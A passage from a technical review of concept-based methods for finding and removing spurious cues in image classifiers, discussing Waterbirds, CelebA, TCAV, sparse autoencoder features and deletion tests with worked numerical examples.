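| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 43.4 ± 2.5% |
| CelebA | Flagged concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8 ± 4.1% |
| CelebA | Random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

On Waterbirds, removing the selected concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points without retraining, while removing random concepts did not improve it. Overall accuracy rose by 4.3 points, but random removal also raised it by 2.7 points, so not all of that gain came from choosing the right concepts.

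### Results on CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious cue is gender, because few of the men are blond. Sagawa and colleagues counted 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images. Vitry and colleagues strengthened the association by choosing training images so that hair colour and gender were 95% correlated.

The worst-group gain of 10.4 points is less certain than the gain on Waterbirds. The test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, the gain amounts to about 19 photographs. The random control also varied widely. Vitry and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors, but ten accuracies can't vary enough to give a standard error of 17.9, so these are presumably standard deviations. If so, the average advantage of flagged concepts over random ones is 8.4 points with a standard error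 of about 5.8, compared with 20.1 points and a standard error of about 3 on Waterbirds.

The flagged concepts were also only weakly correlated with CelebA's gender label. For each concept, Vitry and colleagues measured the correlation between whether the concept was on and the spurious attribute. Among statistically significant correlations, the average size on CelebA was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others. On Waterbirds, where the spurious attribute is the background, the averages were 0.39 and 0.15.

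One likely reason is that the method extracts concepts from small patches. A patch can show a lake, but signs of gender are spread over the whole face. The method found separate concepts for lips and facial hair, eyes with make-up, foreheads, and dark backgrounds, each of which carries a little information about gender. The dark background had one of the stronger correlations, at 0.32. Vitry and colleagues suggest extracting concepts at several scales.

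A concept flagged for "blond" responded to long blond hair. The researchers suspect that it represents the hair's length and shape, which would make it a plausible proxy for gender. But if it also represents the colour, the method has flagged part of what the network is supposed to detect. Looking at the patches can't settle this, because length and colour appear in the same places. A better test would be to change the hair's colour in the photographs while keeping its shape.

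### Results on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the digit. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) introduced the version that Vitry and colleagues adapted. Each digit has a preset colour, and an image of that digit gets this colour with a fixed probability, here 95%, and another colour otherwise. Because the researchers control the colours, they could make audit sets with the training set's colour scheme, with a different scheme, or with no association between colour and digit.

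In networks trained on biased colours, the method correctly flagged concepts related to colour. Their average correlation with the colour was 0.40 to 0.48, depending on the audit set, compared with 0.14 to 0.26 for other concepts. Their names also matched the colour, and concepts flagged for the digit 2, whose colour was blue, got names such as "blue point". However, the method flagged no concepts for the digit 9, whose colour was grey, in any of the ten runs with any audit set, possibly because the networks treated grey as the default and did not represent it strongly.

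But removing the flagged concepts did not help the worst group.

| Audit set | Worst-group accuracy, flagged concepts removed | Worst-group accuracy, random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour scheme as training | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| No association | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Different colour scheme | 30.4% | 19.1% |

Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% without any removal, so removing concepts lowered it or left it about the same in all three cases. The fall was large with the audit set that had no colour association, which is surprising because the bias scores had been accurate there. Random removal was always worse, which suggests that the method had found something specific to colour. The researchers attribute the fall to concepts that mixed colour with digit shape, so that removing one damaged the other.

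*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports similar damage on a dataset of cars with two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object. Methods that suppressed several directions chosen by a language model did worse than an uncorrected linear classifier. Identifying the right cue is evidently not enough if its direction also carries information about the class.

### Comparison with retraining

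In an appendix, Vitry and colleagues compare their results with those Kirichenko and colleagues report for three methods that use group labels. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the network to do well on the group it does worst on. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The table also gives the accuracy of the untreated networks.

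| Method | Use of group labels | Retraining | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing flagged concepts | None | None | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.4% → 53.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | Whole network | 74.9% → 86.7% | 46.9% → 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | Whole network | 74.9% → 91.4% | 46.9% → 88.9% |
| DFR | Small balanced set | Last layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

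The Waterbirds figures are hard to compare because Vitry and colleagues used a smaller network. Their corrected ResNet-18 still did worse than the untreated ResNet-50. On CelebA, both groups used a ResNet-50 and started from similar accuracies, though they used different training images. The gain from removing concepts there is about a quarter of the gain from DFR.

DFR's result suggests that most of the information needed to classify blond men correctly is already in the activations. Removing concepts can stop the network from using a misleading cue, but unlike retraining the last layer, it can't give more weight to neglected core features. Still, removal needs no group labels and doesn't change the network's weights, so an auditor can try it on a trained network before deciding whether to collect labels and retrain.

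### The threshold

An auditor can use the method without labels for the spurious cue, but Vitry and colleagues used such labels to choose its settings. They picked the threshold of 0.55 after comparing the bias scores with the known backgrounds in Waterbirds and the known colours in Colored MNIST. They chose the patch size and the number of concepts in the same way. For CelebA, they reused the Waterbirds settings, so that result better indicates how the method would perform on a new problem.

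The threshold seems low for some networks. On Colored MNIST, a high bias score reliably indicated colour only from around 0.7. With the threshold at 0.55, the method also flagged one or two concepts on average in networks trained on digits with no colour association. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour (0.03 to 0.04), and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another.

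The formula for two classes suggests how such false alarms could arise. A concept that favours the class and is equally common in both kinds of error scores 0.5, just under the threshold. It would pass if it were just over 10 percentage points more common in the false positives than in the false negatives, which could easily happen by chance in a small sample.

### When there are few errors

The worked example shows how uncertain a score from a few errors can be. The rate of 0.70 from ten false negatives has a standard error of about 0.14, and the rate of 0.75 from eight false positives has a standard error of about 0.15. This gives the score a standard error of about 0.11, so a range of two standard errors around 0.725 is 0.51 to 0.94, which includes the threshold. With ten times as many errors and the same rates, the range would be 0.66 to 0.79.

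The number of errors depends on both the network and the audit set. Sagawa and colleagues built the standard Waterbirds validation set from a fifth of the original training photographs, about 1,200 images, and gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. Half of the images therefore have a mismatched background. If the network gets 40% of those wrong, the auditor has about 240 informative errors. An audit set of the same size with the training set's 95% correlation would have only about 60 mismatched images and, at the same error rate, 24 informative errors. Vitry and colleagues describe their Waterbirds audit set as biased in the same way as the training set, but it comes from the validation split, which is balanced in the standard version. Readers need to know which kind of set they used to judge how well the method would work on an ordinary held-out sample.

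A better network also makes fewer errors. Vitry and colleagues suggest finding more errors with stress tests or with images from a different source. These images must still contain the cue, because the method can't extract a concept for water from photographs that contain no water.

A fully trained network may classify every training image correctly, which leaves no training errors to examine. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead applied a fixed perturbation to the training images and recorded which predictions flipped. Images that went against the spurious correlation flipped far more often, apparently because the network had fitted them individually rather than by a general rule. Retraining with more weight on the detected images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. An auditor could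 perhaps examine the concepts in the detected images as if those images had been misclassified.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) looks for spurious concepts in the images that a biased classifier labels most confidently, rather than in misclassified images. It averages the concepts of these images within each class and ranks the concepts by how well they align with the classifier's weights. Such images are plentiful, but the classifier may be confident about a gull over the sea because of the bill as much as the water. Both cues support the same label, so the ranking cannot use a conflict between them to tell them apart.

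## Removing a flagged concept to see what changes

If water contributes 3 to the waterbird logit, removing it should lower the logit by 3. For an edit to the penultimate layer, this is true by definition, so measuring the drop adds no information. Removal is more informative at an earlier layer, where concepts can interact, or in the photograph itself. It is also the only way to find out how many errors the concept causes, because a contribution to a logit does not directly predict that number.

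If removing a concept lowers the class logit, the network uses that concept. The concept is detrimental on images in the affected group, such as waterbirds on land, if removing it makes errors in that group rarer. The network can use a concept that isn't detrimental. For example, removing a bird's bill should lower the logit but add errors. Both tests need a comparison with random removal, which can also raise accuracy, as Vitry and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

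### Deletion and insertion curves

C-Deletion removes concepts in ranked order, and C-Insertion restores them. The area under the logit's curve summarizes the result of either test. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 6 and do not interact. Deleting the largest first gives logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0, while deleting the smallest first gives 6, 5, 3 and 0. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 2.3 with the largest first and 3.7 with the smallest first, so a smaller area means a better ranking. For insertion, a larger area is better.

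*Visual-TCAV* includes a test of this kind for class-level scores. The method applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations, starting from zero, and rescales the positive part to sum to at most 1. It then gives more weight to the feature maps associated with the concept's CAV, counts only the positions where the concept appears, and averages over 200 images of the class. For concepts that appear only occasionally, such as pews in a church, the researchers used only images that contain them.

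They then removed one concept at a time from the last convolutional layer. At each position in the image, the edited activation was

a_new = a − t × max(α − β, 0) v

where α = a · v/‖v‖² is the amount of the concept present, β is its average in images without the concept, and t rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives the average area under the deletion curve by the concept's rank.

| Network | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Rank correlation |
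|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2, ImageNet | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 | 1.00 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50V2, CelebA | 5.87 | 8.70 | – | 1.00 |

The insertion curve here is the deletion curve in reverse, so it adds no independent evidence. The areas under the two curves together give the logit after complete removal. For the ImageNet ResNet, that logit averaged 10.0 without the top concept, 17.9 without the second and 18.9 without the third, so most of the effect came from one concept per class.

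The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each class had only two or three concepts to rank. A random order would be right half the time with two concepts and one time in six with three. Agreement across most of the 49 pairs of concept and class is still unlikely to be luck. However, the score and the deletion used the same CAV, so the test could not reveal whether a "striped" vector partly represents something else.

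Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build the contributions into the network instead of estimating them afterwards. Their network has a sparse autoencoder in the middle, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction, so no part of the activation bypasses the concepts. The layers have no added constants, and each computes a weighted sum of its inputs with weights that depend on the input. The logit is therefore an exact sum over concepts:

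h_y(u) = w₁(u)u₁ + … + w_K(u)u_K

This holds at any layer, not just the penultimate one, with a drop of less than 3% in ImageNet accuracy. But each weight w_k depends on all the coefficients, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others. The effect of removing a concept can therefore still differ from its contribution.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a deletion test on 50 ImageNet classes with eight images each. The logit and accuracy fell faster when concepts were removed in order of their built-in contributions than in order of either of two scores computed afterward, especially in early layers. The two scores were the plain gradient, which leaves out the coefficient, and the Sobol index, which measures how much the output varies when random masks hide concepts. With thousands of concepts, even a rough Sobol estimate took more than 32,000 passes through the network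 per image, so the researchers used far fewer samples than earlier work. The result does not show that built-in contributions are better than gradient times coefficient or integrated gradients.

The steepest early falls came from a few concepts that were active in every image, probably because they represent the average activation. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden falls disappeared, but the built-in contributions still gave the best ranking. These contributions are available only in a network with this design, so they are of little help in auditing an ordinary classifier already in use.

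### Hiding the concept in the photograph

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) removes the concept from the image, so its method needs neither gradients nor access to the network's activations. The method can measure, for example, how much smiling affects the prediction "male".

1. Turn a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector with SigLIP, which represents text and images in the same space as CLIP does, and find the 50 images that match it best.
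2. Compare the phrase's vector with each patch of an image, and select the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, usually about 7% of them.
3. Cover the selected patches. The method tries seven fills, including blur, black and noise, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
4. Subtract the predicted probability for the covered image from the probability for the original.

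The class-level score is the mean difference over the 50 images, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This penalises noisy concepts, but it can also rank a small, steady effect above a large, variable one. For example, a mean of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2, while a mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 1.

To check their scores, Tokas and colleagues blacked out annotated regions, such as the mouth, in 100 images per concept and measured the average change in probability. For a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.615 with these changes, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. On a dataset of everyday scenes, the correlations were 0.315 and 0.030. The comparison favours their method because the measured changes also come from covering part of the image.

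They therefore ran another test, adding a coloured block to a share of the training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained a separate network for each share from 0% to 100%. As a network comes to rely on the block, the scores of ordinary concepts should shrink. The average size of the scores followed this decline closely, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on the everyday scenes, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV. This is better evidence that the scores reflect what the network uses, though it tests only their overall size, not their order.

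Hiding a region is a useful check on a gradient ranking because it does not depend on the layer or concept vector used for the ranking. But it removes concepts less precisely. Covering a mouth, for example, hides both a smile and lipstick. It also cannot hide a concept that has no location, such as lighting.

### Projection and conditional correction

To find out whether a concept is detrimental, the auditor has to remove it from a whole set of images and count the errors. A simple way is to project it out of the activations. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Reactive Model Correction*, start from an existing method called P-ClArC:

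a_new = a − [v · (a − z)] v

Here v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the mean activation of images without the concept. The formula sets the activation's component along v to its average over those images and leaves the part perpendicular to v unchanged.

Projection does not harm other concepts if their vectors are all perpendicular to v, but they rarely are. In an invented example with two activation entries, water points along v = (1, 0) and a hooked bill along (0.6, 0.8). The waterbird logit has the gradient (2, 1), so one unit of either concept adds 2 to the logit. If a third of the images without water contain the bill, z has a component of 0.2 along v.

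| Image | Activation | Logit | Logit after projection | Logit if only images with water get the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on water | (2.1, 0.8) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gull on land | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Projection makes the logit the same on both backgrounds, but it also lowers the logit for the gull on land by 0.8, even though that image has no water in it. If the landbird logit stays at 1.5, the network now misclassifies both gulls. Bareeva and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which an auditor removes the hurdle concept from a classifier that uses hurdles to recognise horses. The hurdle vector overlaps with the stripe vector, so the correction could make it harder for the classifier to tell horses from zebras.

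An inaccurate CAV can also leave much of the concept in place. Bareeva and colleagues added artefacts to images and compared each change in activation with the CAV. For a green box in pictures of cartoon birds, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a pattern-based CAV learned from images with and without the box, and 0.56 for one learned from ordinary examples in the dataset. For light reflections in photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.47. Classifier-based CAVs had lower similarities, between 0.04 and 0.34.

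If the cosine similarity is c, projection leaves √(1 − c²) of the change's length, which is 57% for c = 0.82 and 88% for c = 0.47. Some of what remains is unrelated to the concept, since a green box may also cover a bird's beak. But if the predictions hardly change after projection, the cue may still be present.

To limit the damage to other concepts, Bareeva and colleagues apply the correction only under specified conditions. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, that a detector finds the artefact in the image, or that the artefact has a high contribution. An expert can also decide case by case. They report that the correction then did less damage, while the networks' reliance on the artefacts stayed low. SpuFix similarly subtracts a cue's contribution only where that contribution is above the class average.

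Conditional correction has its own side effect. In the example, the gull on land keeps its logit of 2.0 and its correct label, but the gull on water still drops to 1.2, so water now counts against "waterbird" instead of in its favour. The auditor should therefore recheck every group after the correction, including those the network used to classify well.

### Zeroing sparse autoencoder features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested concept removal in CLIP. At each of CLIP's 12 layers, a sparse autoencoder represents the activation with 49,152 features. The researchers selected the features that were more active in training images with the spurious attribute than in those without it, and set them to zero. They used validation images to choose how large the difference in activity had to be. On CelebA, the task was to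 predict gender, and the spurious attribute was blond hair.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy if other groups may lose up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% → 72.0% | 22.4% → 24.6% | 36.6% |
| CelebA | 92.8% → 93.6% | 77.8% → 81.1% | 86.7% |

These are the best results from any layer. If other groups are not allowed to lose accuracy, the worst-group gains are small, consistent with 14 more correct images out of 642 on Waterbirds and 6 more out of 180 on CelebA. Zeroing ordinary neurons chosen by the same rule did not help on Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by at most 1.1 points.

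The selection rule may partly explain the small gains. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water contain a waterbird, compared with 2% of the images with land. A feature for webbed feet would therefore be more active in images with water, and the rule could select it along with the background features. The rule also ignores whether the class score depends on a feature. A gradient ranking could narrow the list to features that affect the class score, but it wouldn't separate features for webbed feet from features for water.

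The same approach worked better against misleading text. CLIP can label an object as a tiger if someone has written "tiger" on the photograph. Joseph and colleagues compared images with copies that had words added, and zeroed 495 features. Accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading text rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.7 points. The matched pairs probably helped because they differed only in the text.

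### Removal followed by retraining

Removing the water concept doesn't increase the weight on the bird's own features, so the network may have too little evidence left. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* studies this problem in concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. Six people inspected the concepts of two such models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM, and removed those they considered spurious. PIP-Net has roughly 100 to 200 concepts based on image patches, while Post-hoc CBM has about 10 to 30 described in words. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, the dataset of cats and dogs.

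| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Removal | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little but hurt Post-hoc CBM, probably because Post-hoc CBM's short concept list left it few others to use. Retraining with CBDebug, the researchers' own method, gave better results, which suggests that the backgrounds were harmful. An auditor who only removed concepts might have decided that the backgrounds were harmless.

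After people removed the background concepts, ordinary retraining did not solve the problem, because the training images still contained other versions of the cue. Post-hoc CBM's leading waterbird concepts had included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After retraining, they included "water", and the leading landbird concepts included "bamboo" and "green primary color".

CBDebug changes the training data as well. It scores every training image for the removed concepts and trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

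weight = η / (1 − η)

With a perfect classifier, the weight is how often the pair would occur if the removed concepts and the class were independent, divided by how often it actually occurs. If the scores recorded the backgrounds in Waterbirds perfectly, each waterbird on land would get a weight of about 14.7 and each waterbird on water about 0.27. Giving such large weights to only 56 waterbirds on land can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also adds pictures of the removed concepts to low-weight images, for instance by blending bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

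The gains varied a lot between sessions. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation after CBDebug was 16 points. CBDebug can also lower average accuracy. When a language model chose the concepts to remove for CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Removing the concepts without retraining gave an average accuracy of only 19.9%.

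### When suppression changes no predictions

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressed concepts in a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and blurred the parts of the image that activated them. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last grid of activations (7 × 7 positions), then picked eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma tested each feature on the 50 patches that activated it most.

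| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur the matching patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 region around it | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The blurring results suggest that the features correspond to parts of the image that the network depends on. But blurring a region with landing gear also removes an engine and part of the fuselage, while suppression removes only one feature. The network probably uses many features as evidence, and several may respond to the same part. Suppressing groups of related features, as Sharma suggests, would better test whether the network relies on landing gear.

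A result like the 0.098 therefore means only that the network uses this feature slightly. The network may rely more on the visual cue than that, because other features may represent the same cue. The study covers only eight hand-picked features in one network, so it is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

A large effect can also be misleading, because the edited activation may be unlike any of the activations from real photographs that the network's later layers were trained on. The ever-present concepts in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' network are a likely example, since deleting the average activation could disrupt the prediction whatever the image shows. Blurring or blacking out parts of an image can cause the same problem.

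P-ClArC and *Visual-TCAV* reduce the risk by lowering a concept to its usual level in images without it, instead of to zero. Sharma measured the effects of suppression against the autoencoder's reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of the feature. In the aircraft study, suppressing a random feature as a control barely changed the logit, but a sparse autoencoder leaves most features inactive in any one image, and suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. Suppressing random active features, or making random edits of the same size, would be a fairer comparison.

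## How well concept rankings find spurious cues in controlled tests

To count a ranking's misses and false alarms, researchers need to know which cues the network uses. A correlation in the training data doesn't show this. In CelebA, about 99.35% of people with blond hair wear no necktie, so Aslam and colleagues expect "necktie" to score low for the class "blond", but a network can recognise hair colour without using neckties. It is more reliable to plant a cue in the training images and confirm that the network has learned it. Kim and colleagues did this with captions, and their concept scores did well, but the researchers supplied only two candidate cues.

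### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well post hoc explanations reveal a spurious cue that the user does not know about. One of the researchers, Been Kim, had led the work on TCAV. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand radiographs, grading arthritis from knee radiographs, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as the cue.

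To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class and counted how many switched to that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched. Networks that stayed below 10% for every signal and class served as clean controls.

The researchers used three measures to assess each of three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, TCAV, and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influence the network's loss on a given test image. For the hand radiographs, the TCAV concepts were the planted signals and six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge age.

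- Detection of a known signal: when a spurious network sees an image with the signal, does the explanation point to the signal?
- Cause for concern: when the user does not know the signal and examines only images or concepts without it, does the explanation for a spurious network differ from the one for a clean network? If the two are similar, nothing alerts the user.
- False alarms: when a clean network sees an image with the signal, does the explanation wrongly suggest that the network uses it?

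TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but it missed the blur even when the blur was listed. When the signal was not on the list, a statistical test found no difference between the concept scores of spurious and clean networks for any of the planted signals. That does not prove the scores were identical, but they would have given a user little reason to suspect that a network was spurious. TCAV raised no false alarms on the clean networks.

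Saliency maps did worse on false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, using a similarity measure that is near 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. For the tag, the maps of spurious networks scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the task and the type of map. But the maps of clean networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81, so they often highlighted a tag that the network ignored. For the blur, the maps of spurious networks scored only 0.13 to 0.35. (Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand radiographs, so the blur result for saliency maps is uncertain.)

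Training-point ranking could reveal all three signals, but only if the user chose a test image that contained the signal. The top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. They also tended to belong to the test image's class, which is normally a sign of a good explanation and could give the user false confidence in the network.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). They told only some participants about the possible signals. The table gives the median ratings.

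| Explanation | Clean network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Clean network, told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who both knew about the signals and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Among those who did not know, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have made some people hesitate. But 3 is a neutral rating, and people who used training-point ranking also gave the clean network a 3.

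### Why an unknown cue is hardest for supplied concepts

A saliency map of a tagged radiograph can highlight the tag before anyone has thought of it. TCAV can't do this because it scores each concept separately. Suppose that learning to use the tag adds c times the tag's vector to the weights of a class at the penultimate layer. The sensitivity to the wrist is then

(w_y + c v_tag) · v_wrist = w_y · v_wrist + c (v_tag · v_wrist)

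If the two vectors are perpendicular, the last term is zero, and the wrist's score stays the same however strongly the network relies on the tag. Otherwise the score changes, but the auditor has no reason to attribute the change to a tag. TCAV scores also don't add up to a total, so the auditor can't tell from them that a concept is missing. With a decomposition, a large unreconstructed part of the logit would at least show that something is missing.

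Automatic extraction removes the need to think of the cue, but it can also miss cues. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, an early method that cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed for the stripes and the blur. For the tag, 25% might be enough, since 400 tagged images would still give 100 tag segments to group. But a blur that covers the whole background does not form a separate segment.

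Methods that factorise activations don't depend on segmentation, and Vitry and colleagues used one to find the backgrounds in Waterbirds without background labels. But water and bamboo backgrounds are easy to see, so this result is only weak evidence that such methods can find faint signals.

### Ranking thousands of words

Another way to find an unexpected cue is to test a very long list of concepts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) study models that give written answers to questions about images. They start from the 20,000 most common English words and add medical terms. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and a linear regression that predicts these scores from the model's activations gives the word's concept vector. The class-level score is the mean sensitivity of the answer's log-probability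 (for instance, that of "malignant") to the concept.

Researchers tested the method by fine-tuning a model on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red/green and square/circle. They varied how well each feature predicted the label and measured its actual effect on the model by intervention. For six pairs, the correlation between the concept scores and the measured effects was above 0.6. The method failed for the other two, left/right and top/bottom, possibly because CLIP handles position poorly.

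Even the successful tests required renaming some concepts. The names "empty" and "filled" did not come out as significant, so the researchers used "loops" and "spots" instead, and they also had to rename the concepts for striped and solid shapes. They could look for better names because they knew which features they had planted, but an auditor would not know that a name had failed.

A second experiment tested whether the gradient adds anything to plain correlation. One feature in each drawing was negatively correlated with the label in training (−0.8) but positively correlated with it in the audit images. A method that only compares image content with the model's answers is likely to get this feature's direction wrong. The gradient scores got the direction right in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that used CLIP's scores without the model's gradients. This is good evidence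 that the gradient reflects what the model learned, not just which features occur together in the audit images.

Janizek and colleagues also found a cue in a real task, in which a model judged whether skin lesions were malignant. "Tattoo" and a term for bleeding under the skin ranked high, and the images that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The researchers then drew purple dots on pictures of skin. As the rankings had suggested, the dots affected predictions on darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. A long vocabulary can therefore help find a cue it doesn't list, through a related word, but someone has to look at the images to identify the cue.

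Other recent methods use text or errors instead of gradients to find the cue. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image representations into 50 concepts and identifies the spurious ones by comparing them with text descriptions of the object and its background. Removing the spurious concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, but someone must already suspect the background to write such descriptions.

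*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a method that does not require a suspected cue in advance. It compares the concepts in a network's mistakes and uncertain predictions with those in its most confident correct predictions, then edits the images to see which differences change the logits. When the available edits included the right ones for Waterbirds and for a dataset of cars with two planted cues, the method selected them. With its own generated edits, it improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks, but by less than with exact edits. The proposed concepts seem useful, but turning each one into a clean edit is evidently still difficult.

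### A positive score for a caption that never occurred

Even when the right concept is on the list, the ranking can get the sign of its contribution wrong. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained a network on pictures of dogs captioned "dog" and pictures of cats captioned "cat". They then tested it on all four combinations of animal and caption. In one layer, the dog class had a positive derivative along the cat-caption vector for every test image, although no dog in the training set had that caption. The TCAV score would be 1, so an auditor would conclude that the network treats the word "cat" as evidence for the dog class.

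The network's predictions showed the opposite. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a second network to detect the cat caption and measured how consistently the dog prediction required the caption to be absent. They got a score of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The derivative may be positive because training constrains only the differences between logits. A cat caption can raise the dog logit, as long as it raises the cat logit more. Suppose the cat-caption vector is 0.8 times a direction for white text in general plus 0.6 times a direction for the word "cat". Suppose also that the dog logit has a sensitivity of 1 to text and −1 to the word, while the cat logit has a sensitivity of 1 to both.

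| Output | Sensitivity to the cat-caption vector |
|---|---|
| Dog logit | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Cat logit | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | −1.2 |

The margin has the correct sign, although the dog logit does not. This may not fully explain the experiment, because the derivatives were also positive when the researchers replaced the linear concept classifier with a neural network. That network could evidently tell cat captions from dog captions, since it produced the score of 0.96.

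Another possible reason is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the dog logit rises by 0.2 per unit of the caption's coefficient, except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it drops by a total of 2. The coefficient is 0 for an image without the caption and 1 for an image with it, and the gradient is 0.2 at both points. But adding the caption lowers the logit by 2 − 0.16 = 1.84.

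Multiplying by the coefficient only partly fixes this. In an ordinary dog picture, the coefficient of the cat caption should be 0, so its contribution is 0 and it drops out of the ranking for "dog". But in a picture with the cat caption, gradient times coefficient gives +0.2, while the true effect is −1.84. Integrated gradients gives the correct value.

Neither method fixes the white-text example, where the logit is linear. The auditor would need to use the margin or learn a cleaner vector, for instance with other captioned pictures as counterexamples. The caption might not drop out of the ranking for ordinary dog pictures, because a dog caption is also white text. If the dog caption's vector is 0.8 of the text direction plus 0.6 of a perpendicular direction for the word "dog", its projection onto the cat-caption vector is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of 0.

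### Concepts the network does not use

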